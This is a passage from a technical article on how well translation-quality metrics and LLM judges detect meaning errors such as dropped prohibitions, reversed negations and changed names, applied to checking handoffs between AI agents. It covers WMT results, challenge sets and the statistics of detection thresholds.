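| BERTScore | Embeddings of single tokens | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned metric with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
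| COMET-22 | Learned metric with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned metric, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Control that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The last row is a control for comparison with the other metrics. Sentinel-src predicts quality from the source text alone, and its SPA is still 0.509. COMETKiwi-22 also uses the translation but scores barely higher. At segment level, Sentinel-src gives all translations of a passage the same score, so its accuracy should be roughly the share of pairs that the raters tied. YiSi-1, the best metric at that level, agreed with the rater on 56% of pairs.

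At segment level, the older metrics lead COMET-22 only slightly, by at most 0.019. Claude 4 is much further behind, possibly in part because LLMs tend to answer in round numbers. If a judge scores ten translations at 85, calibration can merge them with those at 84, but it cannot separate them from each other.

Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older metrics surprising. Their partial explanation is that the 2025 passages were longer than in earlier years, deliberately hard to translate, and fewer per language pair, and that the languages were more varied. The choice of SPA was not the cause, because when the organisers replaced it with an older measure that ignores how certain each ranking is, YiSi-1's score changed by 0.004 and COMET-22's by 0.008.

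Some teams train their translation systems to score well on a metric, which makes that metric a poor measure of those systems' quality. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, such as general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU. GPT-4.1's agreement hardly changed (0.840). Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. The same should hold for agents. If a developer rewrites a summarisation prompt until the embedding similarity of its summaries goes up, that similarity is no longer evidence that the constraints survive.

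Agreement also depended on the quality of the reference. In three language pairs, raters had rated the professional reference well below the best machine output. The system-level agreement of the overlap and embedding metrics was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those pairs than in pairs with excellent references, while several LLM judges that use no reference did better. A user's request is an excellent record of what the user wants, but it is a poor reference for these metrics because they reward closeness in wording and a good brief is worded differently.

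The metrics had no reference translations for two language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai, which makes this test closer to a handoff between agents. At system level, GEMBA-V2, an LLM judge, scored highest at 0.764, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.725. COMETKiwi-22 scored 0.517, again close to the control's 0.501.

### Translations that fail completely

Averages over ordinary translations are a poor guide to the worst ones, so Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics can pick out catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that a metric flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. For each metric, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data. A threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse, so the results, given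 in percent, are best cases.

| Detector | Serbian | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 86 | 98 | 78 | 46 | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 84 | 39 | 54 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 73 | 77 | 61 | 49 | 19 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 55 | 84 | 58 | 41 | 14 | 13 |
| BERTScore | 50 | 84 | 51 | 36 | 16 | 10 |
| COMET-22 | 42 | 79 | 30 | 44 | 18 | 12 |
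| chrF | 17 | 80 | 36 | 41 | 17 | 9 |
| Sentinel-src | 8 | 76 | 18 | 26 | 14 | 13 |

Every metric scores well on Arabic, including the control that never reads the translation, because failures were so common. If a share d of the translations is catastrophic, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall, a precision of d, and an F1 of 2d/(1 + d). Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, estimate that 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. With d at 0.6, flagging everything gives an F1 of 75%, about what the control achieved. In Serbian, the control's 8% implies that at most about 4% of the translations were catastrophic, so Serbian is the more informative test. GPT-4.1 scored 74% there, compared with 42% for COMET-22 and 86% for a second human.

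In many of these failures, the system used the wrong language or script. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or mixed Bhojpuri with other languages. Using the wrong script is much easier to detect than omitting a prohibition, so a metric that does well on Serbian may still miss a lost constraint.

The Arabic case is closer to a handoff between agents, because the translations kept the content but broke an instruction. Almaghout and colleagues had four LLMs rate the translations with a prompt that required a score of zero for the wrong language or variety. The human raters followed this rule consistently, but the LLMs gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

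In Russian and Estonian, the two human raters rarely agreed on which translations were catastrophic, which limits how well any metric can match their ratings. Some LLM judges agreed with the first rater as well as the second rater did.

### From a score to a yes or no

The task of October 2026 added a question closer to the one that a handoff check must answer. WMT (2026) asks participants to label each translation as error-free or not, so that users can publish the error-free ones without further human work. Since one of the two classes is likely to be much larger, WMT scores the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

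MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct labels in the two classes, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for perfect labels and around 0 for random labels, regardless of how unequal the class sizes are. One baseline is a version of COMET with a threshold.

The title of the organisers' report, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, states their main finding, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues likewise found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human ratings at system level better than conventional learned metrics did, and better than human raters agreed with each other. This helps anyone who wants to check handoffs cheaply without sending them to an outside company, but system-level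 agreement is about averages, not single texts.

The evidence is weaker for single texts. Almaghout and colleagues used the 2025 ESA data to test how well LLMs identify error-free segments. Two human raters, compared with each other, had an F1 of 0.47. Compared with the human raters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.37, Qwen3.5-397B 0.29, GPT-OSS-120B 0.25 and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.05. For missing content, the most common kind of loss in agent handoffs, two human raters scored 0.20 and the LLMs scored between 0.07 and 0.15.

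The human raters disagreed partly because the question was broad. In a passage of several paragraphs, there is nearly always some phrase that one rater marks as a minor error and another accepts. People may agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether a prohibition survived. *How Small Can You Go?* tests models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on a similarly narrow task, critical error detection, in which they judge yes or no whether a translation contains an error that changes the meaning, ignoring style.

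The design of the judge also matters. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers then built a judge called ORBIT, which combines a detailed prompt with example annotations that several experts had agreed on. Its strongest version also merges the output of three models. For each method, the table shows the share of the experts' serious error annotations that it found, and the share of the errors it marked as serious that the experts had also marked.

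| Who or what marked the errors | Serious errors found | Serious marks confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| ORBIT, three models merged | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| ORBIT, one model | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| GEMBA-MQM, an earlier LLM judge | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric that marks errors | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| Raters from the WMT campaign | 26.6% | 62.8% |

An LLM judge can therefore match experts at finding serious errors if it is asked to find errors and given good examples. Popov and colleagues put its cost at about a twentieth of the experts'. If WMT raters missed nearly three quarters of the errors that experts consider serious, as the last row indicates, a metric that disagrees with those raters may sometimes be right. This result covers one language pair, and the researchers selected challenging translations, so errors were probably more common than in an average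 sample. Methods for measuring error detection are also less settled than those for measuring agreement between scores. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) found no established method and proposed one, which WMT adopted in modified form for its 2026 task on marking errors.

### Why agreement is not detection

Both of the main WMT measures test how well a metric ranks translations, but a handoff check requires a decision about a single text. Even a metric that ranks well may be unreliable for that decision. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) reports that, in a test with planted errors, COMETKiwi scored the correct translation above the damaged one in 1,748 of 1,850 English–Greek pairs (94%), and in 149 of 150 pairs with negation errors. But the average gap between the two scores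 was only 0.067. If sentence length or rare words make the scores of correct translations vary by more than that, a damaged translation of an easy sentence can score higher than a correct translation of a hard one. This doesn't affect ranking within a pair, where both translations have the same source, but it makes a fixed threshold unreliable across different sources.

A good ranking across sources also doesn't settle where to put the threshold. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes two judges with nearly the same AUROC. One had a slightly higher MCC at its best threshold, but lost much of it when the threshold moved a little. The other's MCC was nearly as high over a wide range of thresholds. Garland and Berger looked for the second pattern for their entry to the 2026 task because WMT had changed its rating method, and a threshold that suited the 2025 ratings might not suit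 the new ones. A team that sets a threshold on handoffs written by one model faces a similar problem when it switches to another model.

Agreement measures also give little weight to errors that are rare but serious. With 20 translation systems and 100 passages, each passage yields 190 pairs of translations, or 19,000 in all. If one translation turns a prohibition into an order, it appears in 19 of those pairs. A metric that gets all 19 wrong loses 0.001 in accuracy, a small fraction of the gap between YiSi-1 and COMET-22. A metric could miss every such reversal in the data and still rank first, provided that reversals were rare and it handled awkward phrasing and mistranslated words well.

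The weighting of errors adds to this, because MQM counts a reversal as equal to five minor errors. In 2026, WMT computes a score by subtracting from 100 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. A translation that reads "do touch production" and is otherwise flawless would score 90, the same as a faithful translation with four clumsy phrases. Even if a metric predicts both scores exactly, no threshold can reject the first translation and accept the second. The yes-or-no task would label the reversal negative, but it would also label the clumsy translation negative, because any marked error makes the label negative.

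### What an alarm is worth

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 handoffs were damaged and only 7% of the alarms were correct. Now suppose 50 of 1,000 handoffs are damaged, and a better detector catches 80% of them while raising a false alarm on 10% of the faithful ones.

| | Damaged (50) | Faithful (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are right, which is a precision of 30%. The balanced accuracy is 85%, which sounds much better, and the MCC is 0.45. In general, with a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a share d of damaged handoffs,

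precision = h × d / (h × d + f × (1 − d))

The share of damaged handoffs varies widely between models. In the office tasks of Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the approval requirement in 44.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 Nano in 1.2%. If the detector above worked equally well on both, 87% of its alarms would be correct for Sol and 9% for Nano. In many test sets, half the examples are damaged, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in use.

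For 80% of alarms to be correct when 5% of handoffs are damaged, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1% while still catching as many damaged handoffs. At the 10% rate, a job with five faithful handoffs has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Whether 30% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it stops the agents and calls a person, about 70% of those calls will be unnecessary. If it only makes the system attach the user's original wording to the handoff, a false alarm adds a few hundred tokens. In the example, the check would also lower the share of damaged handoffs from 5% overall to 1.2% among those that raise no alarm (10 of 865).

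### Comparing prompts and systems instead of single handoffs

A metric too unreliable to stop single handoffs can still help a developer choose between two models or two summarisation prompts, because random errors average out over many texts. Take the same detector and two prompts, one that damages 5% of handoffs and another that damages 10%. Over 1,000 handoffs each, the first prompt produces 135 alarms and the second 170. Most alarms are false in both cases, but the difference is a little more than two standard errors and points in the right direction. If the developer knows the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, the true share of damage follows from the share of alarms a:

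d = (a − f) / (h − f)

For the second prompt this is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 10%.

The calculation assumes that the detector makes the same kinds of errors on both prompts. If one prompt copies more of the user's wording but also drops more prohibitions, an overlap metric will consistently score it higher, and a larger sample will only make the wrong result look more certain. Gao and colleagues measured this effect on translation data, using an LLM judge to estimate the quality difference between two systems. Their intervals should have contained the true difference 95% of the time, but they were very narrow and contained it only about 30% of the time.

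A statistically significant difference in a metric does not always mean that human raters would see a difference. In the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that two systems had to differ by 0.87 BLEU points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for 80% confidence that the difference in BLEU was statistically significant. They had to differ by 3.0 points for 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly.

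Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have people check a small sample and use it to correct the metric. Applied to two handoff prompts, with the same requests run through both, the estimated difference in quality is

D = λ × m_rest + (h_sample − λ × m_sample)

Here m_rest is the average difference in metric scores on the handoffs that nobody checked, and m_sample and h_sample are the average differences in metric and human scores on the sample. λ sets how much the metric counts, and at zero the estimate uses only the human scores. Suppose the new prompt scores higher on the metric by 0.03 on the unchecked handoffs and by 0.02 on the sample, but human raters score it 0.04 lower on the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.03 + (−0.04 − 0.02) = −0.03, which favors the old prompt.

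On translation data, this method brought the intervals back to nearly 95% coverage and kept them narrower than those from the human sample alone. When many texts are unchecked, the share of human checking it saves is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences, so a correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human ratings can save some checking, because the negative correlation shows up in the human sample and λ becomes negative.

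## Planted translation errors

Researchers can test whether a metric detects a particular kind of error by inserting one, such as a missing negation, into a good translation and checking whether the score falls. They don't need human ratings, because they already know which version is worse, and they can create as many examples as they like instead of waiting for translation systems to make the error. Translation researchers call a collection of these pairs of good and altered translations a challenge set.

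For the request about Dana, a tester would score a faithful brief that says "leave production alone unless Dana has signed off", then change "unless" to "if", which reverses the condition, and score it again. If the scores were 0.91 and 0.90, the metric would have ranked the two briefs correctly, but a fixed threshold would probably miss such a small drop, so the size of the drop matters as much as its direction.

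### Ranking pairs in ACES

The broadest challenge set comes from Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, from deleted words to mistakes that only general knowledge would reveal. Each example consists of a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The result for a metric is a statistic modelled on Kendall's tau:

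τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair is concordant if the good translation scores higher and discordant otherwise, so ties count against the metric. The share of pairs that the metric ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2. COMET-22 had a τ of 0.806 for omissions and 0.546 for mistranslations, so it ranked 90% and 77% of those pairs correctly. The table converts τ to the share ranked correctly for some of the 24 metrics tested in 2022.

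| Metric | Omission | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 72% | 35% |
| chrF | 89% | 57% |
| BERTScore | 88% | 64% |
| COMET-22 | 90% | 77% |
| COMETKiwi (no reference) | 92% | 80% |

All five metrics detected missing text better than wrong text. Agents mostly lose constraints in handoffs by leaving them out, but this result doesn't show that the metrics can tell a harmful omission from a harmless one. Amrhein and colleagues made the omission pairs by deleting a random phrase from the source and translating the rest, so every omission in the set is an error. A metric can do well on this set by penalizing anything that is missing. In a handoff, such a metric would also penalize an agent for leaving out a withdrawn draft.

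BLEU did worse than chance on mistranslations because in many pairs the incorrect translation is closer to the reference than the good one. Amrhein and colleagues built this difficulty into their tests of names and numbers, which have three levels. At the easiest level, the incorrect translation is the good one with a changed name or number. At the second level, it is the reference with a changed name or number, and the good translation is worded much like the reference. At the hardest level, the incorrect translation is still an altered reference, but the good translation is worded quite differently from the reference. For example, the reference might list Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The incorrect translation copies that sentence but replaces Madonna with someone called Garza, while the good translation keeps all three names and rearranges the rest.

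The hardest level most resembles a handoff, in which a faithful brief rewords the request and a damaged one may copy nearly all of it. Amrhein and colleagues report results for names, numbers, dates, units and invented words as one group. On average across this group, BLEU ranked 29% of pairs correctly, chrF 43%, BERTScore 47% and COMET-22 73%. The best metric, a large version of MetricX, reached 86%.

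Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with 33 metrics in a second paper, *ACES*. No metric was best in every category, and some new versions did worse than the previous year's. Metrics that use a reference still depended too much on wording shared with it and made too little use of the source.

### Correct rankings and small falls

ACES counts how often a metric ranks a pair correctly, and Amrhein and colleagues left the size of the difference to future work. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, measured both. They damaged the reference instead of the translation. If h is a translation, r the clean reference and r̃ the damaged one, a metric M gets two results:

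ν = share of passages where M(h, r) < M(h, r̃)

Δ = average of M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)

The violation rate ν is the share of passages in which the damaged reference raised the score, and the gap Δ is the average drop in score. Here the reference contains the error, whereas in a handoff check the request is intact and the new text may be damaged. This makes little difference for a metric that simply compares two texts.

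The test uses 705 English passages, averaging 47 words, with German, Chinese and Korean references. Kim and colleagues damaged the references in seven ways: garbling words, copying in fragments of the English source, substituting a translation in a third language, substituting a neighbouring passage, appending a neighbouring passage, reversing the polarity, and replacing names. GPT-5.5 wrote the reversals and chose the new names. As a check, native speakers compared clean and damaged references in 300 cases per language. They preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

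Reversed polarity rarely led to a wrong ranking, but most metrics' scores fell much less than they did for garbled words.

| Metric | Reversal raised the score | Average fall, reversal | Average fall, garbled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 6% | 5.33 | 19.7 |
| BERTScore | 5% | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| UniTE | 2% | 0.395 | 0.741 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 7% | 0.073 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 4% | 1.16 | 8.10 |

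(UniTE and xCOMET are learned metrics that read the source, the translation and the reference. Each metric has its own scale, so the falls are comparable only within a row.)

The comparison with garbled words is weaker evidence against the metrics than it appears. Kim and colleagues garbled 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference, while a reversal changes only a few words. In their example at the 60% level, the German word for hours, "Stunden", has become "dntneu" with a stray capital at the end, though they describe this noise as leaving the meaning intact. A reader would struggle with a whole passage like that, so it should score lower.

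By a rough calculation, a reversal lowers BERTScore as much as two or three typing errors. The references average about 50 tokens, so the lightest noise garbles about 15. That noise lowered BERTScore by 0.068, or about 0.0045 per garbled token if each lowers the score equally, while a reversal lowered it by 0.011. By the same calculation, a reversal equals about three typing errors for MetricX-24, five for xCOMET, six for chrF and eleven for UniTE. These counts are probably too high, because tripling the share of garbled text less than tripled the drop for every metric, which suggests that the first few errors lower the score by more than the average used here. A BERTScore threshold strict enough to reject reversals would also reject a text with a handful of typing errors.

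The learned metrics also use the source, so a small fall in their scores could mean that they correctly gave little weight to a reference that contradicted it. But typing errors shouldn't have affected their scores either, and they did. BERTScore and chrF don't use the source, so this explanation can't apply to them.

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with each kind of damaged reference. When they reversed the polarity of the references, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. A metric can therefore produce almost the same ranking from references with the opposite meaning, so system-level agreement is not good evidence that a metric detects negation.

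### A changed name that raises the score

Kim and colleagues' main finding is that no metric detects a changed name. Swapping names in the reference raised chrF in 98% of passages, by an average of 43 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This is hard to believe because the new name is normally absent from the translation, so the swap can only remove matching characters and should lower the score slightly.

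The paper's example suggests what happened. In the English source, a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The clean German reference has twelve words. The reference with the "swapped" name has seven, uses a different verb and a different word for "about", and begins with the surname Weber, although the source mentions no person. It is a different translation with a name inserted, rather than an edit of the clean reference. If the other swapped references also came from a different translation, and that translation resembled the one being scored, chrF would rise because of that resemblance, not because of the names.

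The results by number of swapped names fit this explanation. The chrF score rose by 49 points when the passage had few names to swap and by 33 when it had many, as expected if each new name removed part of an accidental match. The learned metrics also did better with more names. The experiment therefore doesn't show that metrics reward a changed name, and it is only weak evidence that they overlook one.

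*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* reports a contrasting result. Translation experts changed only one name in a Greek translation. Five embedding models ranked the correct version higher in 93% to 99% of 150 pairs, and COMETKiwi did so in 99%. This test is more relevant to a handoff that names Priya instead of Dana as the approver, though it still only measures ranking within a pair.

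### Which errors escape which metrics

The same English–Greek test covers 15 kinds of error. Two experts planted one error in each professional translation and approved every result. The embedding models used cosine similarity to compare the English source directly with the two Greek versions. The table shows the range of the embedding models' accuracies and COMETKiwi's accuracy for the errors that matter most in instructions.

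| Planted error | Embedding models, ranked correctly | COMETKiwi, ranked correctly | COMETKiwi, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 90–95% | 99% | 0.105 |
| Omission | 81–93% | 99% | 0.120 |
| Modality (such as obligation or permission) | 79–96% | 98% | 0.037 |
| Who did what to whom | 69–88% | 99% | 0.156 |
| Number | 97–99% | 89% | 0.015 |
| Date or time | 93–100% | 72% | 0.003 |
| Tense or aspect | 47–71% | 83% | 0.011 |
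| Pronoun | 40–61% | 89% | 0.013 |

COMETKiwi is better at detecting most of these errors but worse at numbers and dates. Its average gap for a wrong date is 0.003, about a fortieth of the gap for an omission, so a threshold that catches omissions would miss nearly every changed deadline. The embedding models detect changed dates and numbers but perform close to chance on pronouns, so they could miss a handoff in which "she must approve" has become "he must approve".

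Multilingual E5 ranked more negation pairs correctly than any other embedding model (95%), but its average gap was the smallest, at 0.015. This is partly because E5 gives high cosines to nearly everything, so its gaps are small for all errors and comparing them with another model's would be misleading. Developers therefore can't simply reuse a threshold that works with one embedding model when they switch to another.

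Weakening "must" to "should" is a change of modality, and the gaps for modality are also modest. BGE-M3, the most accurate embedding model overall, ranked 93% of modality pairs correctly with an average gap of 0.023, roughly half its gap for negation. The category also includes changes of possibility and certainty, so the result for obligations alone could be better or worse.

In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested whether metrics react more to an error than to a harmless change. They had GPT-4o-mini translate classical texts and then made small changes to the English. Two specialists checked the changes, and those they accepted make up the final set. It has 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change, such as adding a person's name in Chinese characters or dividing sentences differently.

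To compare metrics with different scales, Quinjica and colleagues standardized each metric's falls:

z = (fall − the metric's average fall) / standard deviation of its falls

They then estimated the average z for each kind of change. In the table, GEMBA is an LLM judge that also sees the reference.

| Change | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | GEMBA | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pronoun | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
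| Subject omitted | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Wrong word | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.36 |
| Wrong title, such as king for duke | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| Wrong tense | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| Harmless: name added in Chinese | −0.49 | −0.31 | −0.73 | −0.35 |
| Harmless: sentences divided differently | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.74 | −0.42 |

A negative value for an error means only that the score fell by less than that metric's average. The formula doesn't support Quinjica and colleagues' reading of a negative value as a failure, and in places as a sign that the metric scored the damaged text higher. The average depends on the other changes in the test, one of which replaces the English translation with modern Chinese. That replacement has a z of 2.55 for chrF, a change so drastic that it makes all the small ones look negligible.

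Comparing errors with harmless changes avoids this problem, because a given metric measures both on the same scale. COMET-22 reacted no more to a duke becoming a king than to a name in brackets (−0.50 and −0.49). Something similar could happen if a handoff replaced "the security lead" with "the team lead". For chrF, the four kinds of wrong word or form in the table also lie close to the harmless changes, as one would expect from a metric that counts characters. MetricX-24 separates errors from harmless changes most consistently, though only narrowly for tense. GEMBA reacted strongly to wrong words but barely more than average to a missing subject.

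Quinjica and colleagues conclude that no metric is reliable for every error. Amrhein and colleagues reached the same conclusion for ACES and recommended combining metrics. An embedding model, for example, could catch the date errors that COMETKiwi misses. But each additional metric brings its own false alarms, and none of these tests measures how many there would be on varied but faithful text.

### Errors that nobody planted

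The two versions in a planted pair share a source and most of their wording. Real translations can differ in both, and the good results on planted pairs can disappear. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 language-model translations of Chinese social media posts into English. People rated the translations from 0 to 3 and marked how serious the errors were.

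| Scored by | Error-free translations | Translations with severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (0 to 3) | 2.33 | 0.29 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| xCOMET | 0.568 | 0.743 |
| BERTScore | 0.573 | 0.622 |

Translations with severe errors had higher average scores on all three metrics. In one example, the writer of a post asks how many "metres" someone paid, using a slang word for money. The literal translation turns this into a question about how many metres the person bought, and its xCOMET score was 0.88. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to such literal translations, which follow the source closely but miss its point. Of all the translations, 29% had an xCOMET score above 0.7 and a human rating of 0 or 1.

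The two columns contain different posts, so some of the difference in scores may come from the posts themselves. For example, plain posts might be easier to translate without errors and also get lower scores. The metrics would still be poor safeguards, because the handoffs they would have to check also come from different requests. If the two groups' scores have roughly the same spread, a threshold on xCOMET would have accepted a larger share of the translations with severe errors than of the error-free ones.

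Slang is an extreme case, but agents face a milder version of the problem. A user who writes "don't nuke prod" wants the agent to leave the production system alone. A brief that repeats the phrase exactly would score very well, even if the next agent thinks it forbids only complete deletion.

### Sensitivity and frequency

Planted errors show how sensitive a metric is to each kind of error, but not how often those errors occur. A metric's overall score on a challenge set depends on the mix of errors the researchers chose. In the English–Greek test, negation errors make up 8% of the examples because the experts wrote 150 for each main category. Overall, COMETKiwi ranked 94% of pairs correctly and BGE-M3 89%. On the 225 examples of wrong numbers and dates, BGE-M3 scored 98% and COMETKiwi 84%. On omissions, COMETKiwi scored 99% and BGE-M3 84%. A team choosing between the two would first have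 to find out which errors its own agents make.

Reversals, the usual example in discussions of metrics, may be fairly rare in translation by current models. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters translate 216 sentences between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Each sentence had an affirmative and a negated version. The models preserved the polarity of the main clause in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% into English. They did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

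Nguyen and colleagues used an LLM judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, to decide whether a negation had survived. They also calculated COMET, COMETKiwi and chrF, but only as measures of general quality, because earlier research had found that such metrics often score polarity incorrectly. No humans checked the judge's verdicts in this test. In a related test, where the researchers had manipulated the models to reverse the meaning of sentences, human annotators agreed with the judge on 94% of the outputs.

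Searching for the word "not" would have taken less effort but been less accurate. On a second set of short sentences, Nguyen and colleagues used simple rules to look for negation words. The rules flagged 49 translations from Chinese as having lost their negation, but inspection showed that 44 had kept it in another form, such as "unclear" for "not clear" or "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied". A handoff check using the same rules would raise a false alarm whenever an agent turned "do not touch production" into "leave production alone".

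The low rate of lost negations doesn't carry over to handoffs, because models are prompted to translate the whole sentence, while a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries dropped 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. In most of those cases, the summary probably still read well and contained no reversed sentence for a metric to find.

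## Embedding similarity tested on adversarial paraphrases

Most planted translation errors are small edits, so the good and damaged versions share most of their wording. A handoff check also has to accept a brief that restates the request in entirely different words. An adversarial paraphrase test covers both demands in a single language. Half of its pairs have nearly the same words but different meanings, and the other half have the same meaning but few words in common.

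A test needs both near-copies that change the meaning and free rewordings that preserve it, because a metric could pass on the near-copies by rejecting everything or on the rewordings by accepting everything. The combination is hardest for a metric that follows word overlap. Such a metric scores the near-copies above the rewordings, so no threshold can accept the rewordings and reject the near-copies.

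### The same words in a different order

The phrases "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different trips. An agent told to "copy production to staging" would overwrite the live system if it copied staging to production instead. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a large test built from such pairs because existing data contained so few. Of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, only about 1,000 had identical words, and 80% of those meant the same thing. A model trained on this data can do well by assuming that sentences that share words have the same meaning.

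To make near-copies with a different meaning, the team had a program label each word by its part of speech and mark names of people and places. A language model then rearranged words with the same label, and the program kept a result only if it read about as naturally as the original. The rearranging changed the meaning in 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. To get more pairs with the same meaning, the team translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back and kept results that shared nearly all their words with the original. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs where at least four agreed. The full set has 108,463 pairs.

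The table gives accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs and on adversarial pairs made from Quora questions, before and after adding about 12,000 adversarial pairs to the training data.

| Model | How it compares two sentences | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | One vector per sentence, almost no word order | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | One vector per sentence, with word order | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
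| BERT | Reads both sentences together | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these adversarial pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. Before the extra training, all three models scored little better than that, or worse. Afterwards, BERT reached 85% and still scored 90.5% on ordinary pairs. The BiLSTM works most like an embedding check, since it encodes each sentence separately and applies a threshold to the cosine between them. It improved only to 57.6%, below the 69% from calling every pair different. With far more training data, on Wikipedia sentences, it reached 81%, compared with 92% for BERT. A model that encodes sentences separately can therefore learn word order, but it needs more examples and learns it less well.

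The benefit of adversarial training carried over only partly to other text. Zhang and colleagues tested another model that compares the two sentences directly on Wikipedia pairs. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 46% without adversarial training, 71% after training on adversarial Quora pairs, and 93% after training on adversarial Wikipedia pairs. Adversarial examples from news or encyclopedias may likewise help less with agent handoffs than examples from actual handoffs.

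The paraphrases in PAWS also share nearly all their words, so it doesn't test paraphrases that are worded differently. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) was meant to fill that gap with paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

### One word replaced or negated

PAWS rearranges words but does not add a "not" or replace a word with its opposite. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested such edits on 1,000 Reddit comments in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. They changed each comment in six ways. Four edits replaced one word with a hand-picked synonym, a hand-picked antonym, a different word that BERT proposed for the gap, or a misspelling. The other two negated either the main verb or the word that the antonym replaced. The resulting pairs share about 93% of their words, compared with 56% and 61% in two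 standard test sets for sentence similarity.

The team compared the average cosines of the six groups for 60 sentence encoders, adjusting for how similar each encoder rates random sentences. Whether an encoder noticed negation depended mainly on its training data:

- Encoders trained only on questions and answers barely noticed it. A negated answer can still be an answer to the same question, so their training gave them no reason to.
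- Encoders trained on paraphrases and entailment data reacted strongly, except for one very small model. In entailment data, the negated sentence serves as an example of a contradiction.
- Encoders trained on everything available, 1.17 billion pairs, were again insensitive. Entailment data made up only 0.24% of the total, and most of these encoders rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than one with a synonym.

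The standard similarity benchmarks do not show this difference. Of two encoders with nearly identical average benchmark scores (81.07 and 81.12), one gave negated sentences very high similarity and the other did not. A developer choosing an embedding model therefore can't tell from its benchmark rank whether it will detect a dropped "not".

### Why averaging hides a small edit

Suppose a metric matches each of a message's 50 tokens with its counterpart in the request and averages the similarities. In a damaged message, the one token that the agent changed matches at 0.60 and the other 49 match at 0.98, for an average of about 0.97. In a faithful paraphrase, every token matches at 0.90, so the metric scores it lower than the damaged message.

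Damaged: (49 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 50 = 0.972

Faithful: (50 × 0.90) / 50 = 0.900

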